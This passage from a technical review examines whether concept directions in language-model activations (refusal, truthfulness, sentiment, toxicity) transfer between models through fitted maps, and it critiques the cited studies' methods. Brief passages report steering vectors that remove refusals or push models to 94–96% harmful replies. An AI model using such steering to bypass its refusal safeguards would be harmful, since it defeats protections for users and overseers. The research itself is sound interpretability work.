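The toxicity axis contrasts toxic online comments with news articles, and the factual axis contrasts exam questions with an opinion survey. A classifier could separate either pair by topic or format alone. The four axes built from mismatched datasets like these have an average AUROC of 0.99 in the similar models, compared with 0.88 for sentiment and 0.77 for emotion, which each take their positive and negative examples from a single dataset. The overall average of 0.95 therefore overstates how well meaning transfers.

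The ten-way classifier has the same weakness, because most of its categories come from different benchmarks. It confused gender bias and racial bias, the two categories that share a benchmark. On Mistral, it recognised every gender-bias prompt but only 1% of the racial-bias prompts, as we would expect if it had learned to recognise the benchmark.

Sharing a dataset doesn't guarantee well-matched examples either, and the perfect score for sycophancy may mean that its two sets of examples differ in some obvious way. The refusal axis provides better evidence. Kim and Han tested its classifier, without retraining it, on XSTest, where safe and unsafe requests use the same alarming words. The average AUROC for the four similar models was 0.96. In Tsatsos's study, the best classifier that saw only the text reached 0.73 on XSTest. The two studies trained their classifiers differently, but the gap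 suggests that more than vocabulary transfers.

Dataset differences also don't explain why the directions agree. The average cosine among the four models was 0.81 for the axes that contrast two benchmarks and 0.78 for the other six.

### What a cosine of 0.79 means

Kim and Han tried seven depths in each model and chose the layers that maximised agreement between families, which inflates the cosines. This choice used labelled examples from every model, so the model they left out wasn't completely new. The effect on detection seems small. The average AUROC over all five models was 0.91 with every model at five-eighths of its depth and 0.90 with the chosen layers.

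A more basic difficulty is that anchor coordinates give more weight to directions in which the anchors vary a lot. Suppose that, within one model, the anchors' variance is nine times as large on the first coordinate as on the second. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but the cosine between their anchor coordinates is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. A cosine of 0.79 should therefore be compared with the cosines between unrelated axes. Kim and Han show a plot in which different axes form separate clusters, but they don't report the average cosine between different axes. Some anchors also come from the benchmarks that define the axes, including the mathematics and toxicity benchmarks, which may make these axes easier to match. However, the low cosines for Gemma show that the method doesn't always produce high ones.

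### Steering a model that was left out

Kim and Han steered Mistral without computing an axis from its own labelled examples. For each axis, they averaged the anchor coordinates from the other four models to get a vector c. They then used Mistral's own Â to convert c into a direction in Mistral, v = Âᵀc, which is a weighted sum of Mistral's anchor activations. The table shows how much the output changed between pushes of −5 and +5 along v.

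| Measure | Transferred direction | Mistral's own direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of safe replies, WildJailbreak | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Share of safe replies, JailbreakBench | +0.43 | +0.44 | +0.07 |
| Share of safe replies, XSTest | +0.46 | +0.55 | +0.02 |
| Positive sentiment, from 0 to 1 | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
| Probability of anger minus that of joy | +0.53 | +1.17 | −0.12 |

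The transferred direction had 71% to 98% as much effect on safe replies as Mistral's own direction, but less than half as much on sentiment and emotion. One possible reason is that converting a direction to anchor coordinates and back doesn't recover it exactly, even within one model. With the variances above, the direction (1, 1) comes back as (9, 1), which is 39 degrees away.

These pushes damaged the model. Even the random direction cut its accuracy on mathematics problems from 0.64 to about 0.15 at both extremes. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if another model judged it safe, so they may have counted some incoherent replies as refusals. But the random direction hardly changed the share of safe replies, so damage alone can't explain the result, though the researchers tried only one random direction. Neither the transferred direction nor Mistral's own changed the bias measures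 consistently.

### The case of Gemma

Kim and Han don't identify why Gemma differs. Classifiers trained only on Gemma still had an average AUROC of 0.92 on Mistral, almost the same as those trained only on Llama (0.94), even though Gemma's axes had an average cosine of just 0.20 with Mistral's. The study of the assistant axis also found a similarity between a larger Gemma 2 model and other models. Its first component ordered roles much as Qwen's and Llama's did.

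Scaling may be part of the explanation. Kim and Han didn't standardise the coordinates, so a few with unusually large values could dominate Gemma's cosines. They could check this by repeating the analysis with standardised activations. Alternatively, they could score the same prompts along each model's own axis and correlate the scores, which would need no anchors.

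## Can an axis be moved into another model?

Researchers can move an axis from model A to a separately trained model B by running both on the same texts, fitting a map from A's activations to B's, and applying the map to the axis. If they still have the labelled examples, they don't need a map, because they can run the examples through model B to find its own axis. A map helps when the examples are missing, or when researchers want to move something that takes a lot of compute to train, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They can also use a map to test how similarly two models represent a concept.

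### Fitting the map

Write h_A and h_B for the two models' activations on the same text. The usual map is affine, which means a matrix plus a constant vector:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b.

M has one row for each entry of B's activation and one column for each entry of A's, so the two models can have different widths. Ridge regression chooses M and b to minimise

Σ ‖h_B − M h_A − b‖² + α‖M‖²,

where the sum runs over the texts. If both models have about 4,000 entries per activation, M contains 16 million numbers, and the penalty α discourages it from fitting accidents of the sample. The texts are usually neutral, such as sentences from Wikipedia, and carry no labels for the concept. An axis that still works after passing through such a map is evidence that the two models represent the concept in corresponding ways. (Kim and Han's anchor prompts serve a similar purpose without fitting a matrix.)

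A stricter choice is a rotation, which can turn or reflect the activations but not stretch them. The best rotation is R = UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of Σ h_B h_Aᵀ, computed after subtracting each model's average activation. Statisticians call this the orthogonal Procrustes solution.

### Two rules for moving a direction

A steering direction is a displacement δ added to an activation. Adding δ to A's activation h_A moves the corresponding activation in B from M h_A + b to M(h_A + δ) + b. The constant b cancels in the difference, leaving Mδ, so we convert a steering direction from A to B by multiplying it by M.

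A probe turns an activation into a score, w·h_A. In model B we only have h_B, so we need a map in the opposite direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. Substituting it into the score gives

w·h_A ≈ w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c.

The moved probe is therefore Nᵀw, the transpose of the reverse map applied to w. The constant w·c shifts every score equally, so it affects only where the cut-off should be set.

Suppose M = diag(2, 1), so B's first coordinate is twice A's and the second is the same. The reverse map is N = diag(0.5, 1). The direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 1) as a steering direction and (0.5, 1) as a probe, and the cosine between the two is 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees. Take two texts with activations (3, 1) and (1, 4) in A. The probe (1, 1) scores them 4 and 5. Their activations in B are (6, 1) and (2, 4), and the moved probe again gives 4 and 5. Using (2, 1) as the probe would give 13 and 8, which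 reverses the order.

If the map is a rotation R, both rules give Rw, because the inverse of R is Rᵀ, whose transpose is R. The rules differ only when the map stretches some directions more than others.

In real models, N isn't exactly the inverse of M. No inverse exists when the widths differ, and the ridge penalty shrinks both matrices.

### Between sizes of one family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between the activations of a smaller and a larger model from each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They trained the maps for both directions together, with a penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back didn't recover the original. To test a map, they ran the early layers of one model, converted the activations, and ran the later layers of the other. Going from GPT-2 small to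 GPT-2 medium gave a next-token loss of 3.08, about the same as the small model's 3.07 but worse than the medium model's 2.77. The Gemma map was less accurate, with a loss of 3.28 going from the 2-billion-parameter model to the 9-billion one, compared with 2.52 and 2.36 for the two models alone.

Moving an SAE requires both rules. Its encoder rows work like probes, so they go through the reverse map, and its decoder columns are directions to add, so they go through the forward map. The moved Gemma SAE left 42% of the variance in the larger model unexplained, compared with 21% in the model it came from. Some loss was unavoidable, because an SAE from a narrower model can only cover as many dimensions as that model has. In Pythia, though, training that started from a moved SAE reached high levels of explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than training that started from random weights.

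Averaged over eight datasets, probes trained on Pythia-70M were about as accurate in Pythia-160M as probes trained on Pythia-160M itself. Probes limited to a few SAE features lost more accuracy, especially on programming languages and natural languages, until the researchers retrained them on the same features.

Chen and colleagues used translated speeches from the European Parliament to compute the mean difference between activations on English and on another language. They then used this difference to steer the Gemma models' replies to English prompts. The table shows the percentage of replies in the intended language for 6 of the 20 languages. Without steering, this percentage was never above 1%.

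| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Hungarian | 2 | 1 | 72 | 6 |

Across all 20 languages, moved vectors averaged 22% in the larger model and 29% in the smaller one, compared with 32% and 54% for the models' own vectors. Most moved vectors worked either nearly as well as the model's own or hardly at all, which the averages don't show. In French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the larger model's own vector did much worse than the moved one, so it is a poor baseline for those languages.

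Chen and colleagues found a similar split among SAE features in GPT-2. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, and classed features that fired on every version as structural and the others as semantic. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. It is therefore hard to predict whether a particular semantic axis will transfer well.

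### The linear representation transferability hypothesis

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why such maps should exist. Two models that share a tokenizer and training data may learn the same large set of features and each store a different linear projection of it. An affine map could then convert one model's activations into the other's at suitable layers. The hypothesis allows for some error but does not specify how much.

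They tested it by moving steering vectors between the same two sizes of Gemma 2. A vector for removing refusals had about the same effect whether it came from the model itself or from the other size, although each point on their curves averages only 15 replies. On most of the multiple-choice tasks they used, the larger model's answers shifted similarly whether they steered it with its own vectors or with the smaller model's.

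Their formula for moving a steering vector adds the map's constant term, which should cancel because a steering vector represents a difference between activations. Adding it would give every moved vector the same unrelated component, so their results may understate how well the vectors transfer.

Bello and colleagues' comparison of SAE dictionaries is not strong evidence for the hypothesis, though they also present it as such. They predicted the 16,384 feature directions of an SAE on the smaller model from those of an SAE on the larger one, with a total error of about 114. If each direction has length 1, as is usual, predicting zero for every direction would give an error of 128. A regression with 3,584 predictors, the width of the larger model, would reduce that to about 113 by chance. Their random matrices gave much larger errors, perhaps only because the entries in those matrices were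 larger.

Bello and colleagues didn't know whether a very small model could steer a much larger one, but it apparently can within one model family. *VERS* (2026) reports that a direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, moved by ridge regression into Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion, shortened their reasoning and reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt. The steering strength had to be tuned for each model. Transfer the other way, to read larger models' activations with a tool trained on the small one, worked less well. The tool describes activations in words and rebuilds them from those words. It recovered 63% of the variance in the small model's activations but only 33% to 39% in those of two larger models. It needs much more of the activation than a probe does, so a single axis might not be as hard to read.

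### Across families

*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer et al., 2025) moved steering vectors between model families as well as between sizes. According to Bello and colleagues, the paper by Oozeer and colleagues mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder as the map, trained it on the same data as the steering vectors, and had mixed or negative results with affine maps. A nonlinear map can succeed where an affine one fails, but its success is weaker evidence that the two models share an axis, because the shift it produces can depend on the starting activation. There may therefore be no single direction in the second model that corresponds to the one in the first.

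Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, had better results using linear maps to move concept vectors between the chat versions of Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B. They tested 11 concepts, including harmfulness, happiness and sycophancy. They first fitted each map on the same texts that defined the concept, then repeated the test using texts for a different concept to fit the map. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies after steering towards harmfulness. The paired figures are for the two possible source models.

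| Steered model | No steering | Own vector | Moved, map from harmfulness texts | Moved, map from other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 0 | 96 | 96, 96 | 94, 36 |
| Qwen2 | 0 | 88 | 90, 88 | 42, 32 |
| Llama3.1 | 4 | 100 | 96, 98 | 38, 64 |

The near-perfect results with maps fitted on harmfulness texts are weak evidence that the models are alike. Huang and colleagues put no penalty on the size of the map's weights. When there are fewer texts than entries in an activation, such a map can reproduce the second model's activation for every text exactly. A mean difference is a weighted sum of those activations, so the map turns the first model's mean difference into the second model's, even if the two models have nothing in common. Their control, a matrix of random numbers, can't rule out this explanation because it wasn't fitted to anything.

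Maps fitted on other texts provide a real test of transfer. With them, the average share of harmful replies fell from 94% to 51%, still far above the rate without steering. With the same maps, the fear vector noticeably raised the fear rating in only one of six cases. Seven other concepts, such as an AI's desire to survive, transferred better. But their texts all used the same two-choice format, so a map fitted on one concept may have captured how models answer such questions in general.

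### Do probes or steering directions travel better?

Sadeghi and Becker compared probing and steering on the same pairs of models, which none of these studies did. They used the three models and two concepts from their earlier comparison within a single model. For each ordered pair of models, they fitted a forward and a reverse map on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts. They moved the probe using the probe rule and the mean difference using the steering rule, then compared both with the second model's own directions.

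For probes, they measured how much of the above-chance AUROC of the second model's own probe the moved probe kept. If the second model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96 and the moved probe has 0.90, this share is (0.90 − 0.50)/(0.96 − 0.50), or 87%. For steering, they divided the effect of the moved mean difference by the effect of the second model's own mean difference, comparing the two at the same level of side effect. The table gives both percentages.

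| From → to | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Qwen | 81 | 64 | 89 | 93 |
| LLaMA → Gemma | 89 | 44 | 86 | 72 |
| Qwen → LLaMA | 83 | 54 | 91 | 65 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88 | 53 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma → LLaMA | 91 | 62 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89 | 69 | 91 | 81 |

Probes moved into another model kept 81% to 91% of their performance, while moved mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect. The probe kept a larger share in 11 of the 12 cases. Each of the three models appears in eight of the 12 cases, so the cases aren't independent evidence.

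The comparison also favours probes because a high AUROC falls more slowly than the separation d′. A probe with an AUROC of 0.96 that loses a third of its d′ still keeps 82% of its AUROC above chance. Measured by d′, the moved probes kept 65% to 79%. This was a larger share than steering kept in 9 of the 12 cases, including all six for truthfulness. Sadeghi and Becker used another axis to make models answer "I don't know". The AUROCs for this axis were further from 1, and moved probes kept 82% to 92% of d′. The moved mean differences had 30% to 79% of the effect of the models' own, so probes kept more in all six pairs.

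Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker set thresholds of 80% for strong sharing and 50% for weak sharing. By this rule, the models shared both uses of the axis, probing and steering, in two cases and only probing in one. The other nine cases were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the thresholds. Probes therefore tended to transfer better than steering among the three models, but the size of this advantage is uncertain.

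The choice of rule affected transfer far more than whether a direction was used for probing or steering. Moving probes into Gemma by the steering rule instead of the probe rule reduced the share kept from 86–91% to between −10% and 17%. Moving Gemma's mean differences into the other models by the probe rule instead of the steering rule reduced the steering effect from 62–81% to between −13% and 7%. The probe rule preserves only what a direction detects, and the steering rule preserves only how it steers. Gemma's own mean difference, for example, steers well but separates the classes poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

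### Different direction, same effect

A direction moved into another model can steer that model without resembling the model's own direction. For sentiment, the mean differences moved into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet they produced 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that most of the length of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions unrelated to sentiment.

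Suppose only the second coordinate affects the output, the model's own direction is (3, 1), and the direction moved from another model is (−1, 1). Their cosine similarity is −0.45. But when both are scaled to length 1, they increase the second coordinate by 0.32 and 0.71, so both steer the output the right way and the moved direction has the larger effect.

Vision-language models show the same pattern. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that emotion vectors computed from text and moved between architectures still steered selectively, although their cosines with the receiving model's own vectors were only 0.18 to 0.29. A low cosine after the move therefore doesn't show that the axis failed to transfer.

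### Is the loss in the models or in the map?

When a moved axis works badly, the two models may represent the concept differently, or the map may be inaccurate. Sadeghi and Becker's maps predicted 48% to 70% of the variance in activations on new neutral texts but only 13% to 47% on texts about the concepts. The fit was worst for truthfulness (13% to 26%), which also lost more of its steering effect than sentiment did. A plausible reason is that Wikipedia sentences are nearly all true, so they provide little information about how one model's truth axis corresponds to the other's. But poor fit doesn't fully explain the weaker steering, because among the truthfulness pairs, LLaMA to Gemma had the best fit and the weakest steering.

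The earlier studies also suggest that the map limits transfer. Each Gemma model's own vector produced Greek in over 80% of replies, so both models represent Greek well, but the vector moved from the smaller model to the larger one produced Greek in only 4%. Chen and colleagues had fitted the map on web text, and moved vectors worked better for languages that are more common in that text. Vectors for following formatting instructions also transferred weakly. The researchers suspect this is because they computed these vectors just after the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, which were absent from the text used to fit the map. Huang and colleagues kept the models and the harmfulness vectors the same but changed the texts used to fit the map, and the effect nearly halved.

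Better maps also improve transfer. Most researchers pair one layer of each model, often at the same relative depth. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, instead let each layer of one model draw on several layers of the other, with weights that depend on the input. They tested 42 ordered pairs from seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Their maps reconstructed activations more accurately than the alternatives and transferred a hallucination probe and a steering intervention better. Limiting each layer to a single source layer worsened every retrieval score. Some apparent disagreement between models may therefore come from comparing the wrong layers.

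A matrix more flexible than a rotation, by contrast, adds little. Sadeghi and Becker found that a rotation moved probes about as well as ridge regression in 10 of 12 cases; the two exceptions were sentiment probes moved into Gemma. They didn't test steering with a rotation, but Murphy and Brostow did, using directions for single words. Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations on 6,000 words and moved the directions for 300 others between language models of different families. They measured how each moved direction changed the probabilities of about 2,500 other words, then correlated these changes with those produced by the receiving model's own direction. At middle depth, the correlation was 0.78 with a rotation, which is 92% of the 0.85 reached with the best linear map.

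Most of the remaining difference came from stretching, as in the diag(2, 1) example. When Murphy and Brostow added a step to the rotation that rescaled directions according to how much each model's vectors vary along them, the correlation rose to 0.84. They also partly explain why rotations work so well. Before each component reads the residual stream, the model divides the activation by its overall size. This step is compatible with rotating the coordinates but not with stretching them unevenly, so the angles between directions in a model aren't arbitrary. However, this limits only how one model can be rewritten without changing its behaviour, and doesn't explain why two separately trained models end up nearly a rotation apart.

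The models' training can matter more than the type of map. A rotation moved the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from the text-only Llama-3.1-8B into the image patches of Qwen3-VL-2B, which then reported an elephant in a photo of a dog. Over 24 such object pairs and four source models, this worked in 87% of tests, against 99% for the receiving model's own vectors. In image classifiers trained without any text, moved vectors had 23% of the effect of the classifier's own, and the best linear map, which can also stretch the space, raised this to only 27%.

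A direct test for the truth axis would be to refit Sadeghi and Becker's maps on unlabelled text that contains many false statements as well as true ones. The sample would need many more texts than the activations have entries, and would have to exclude the texts used to compute the axis, to avoid the problem with Huang and colleagues' first test. If the moved mean difference steered nearly as well as the model's own, the map caused most of the loss. If it stayed near its current average of 58%, a difference between the models would be the more likely explanation.
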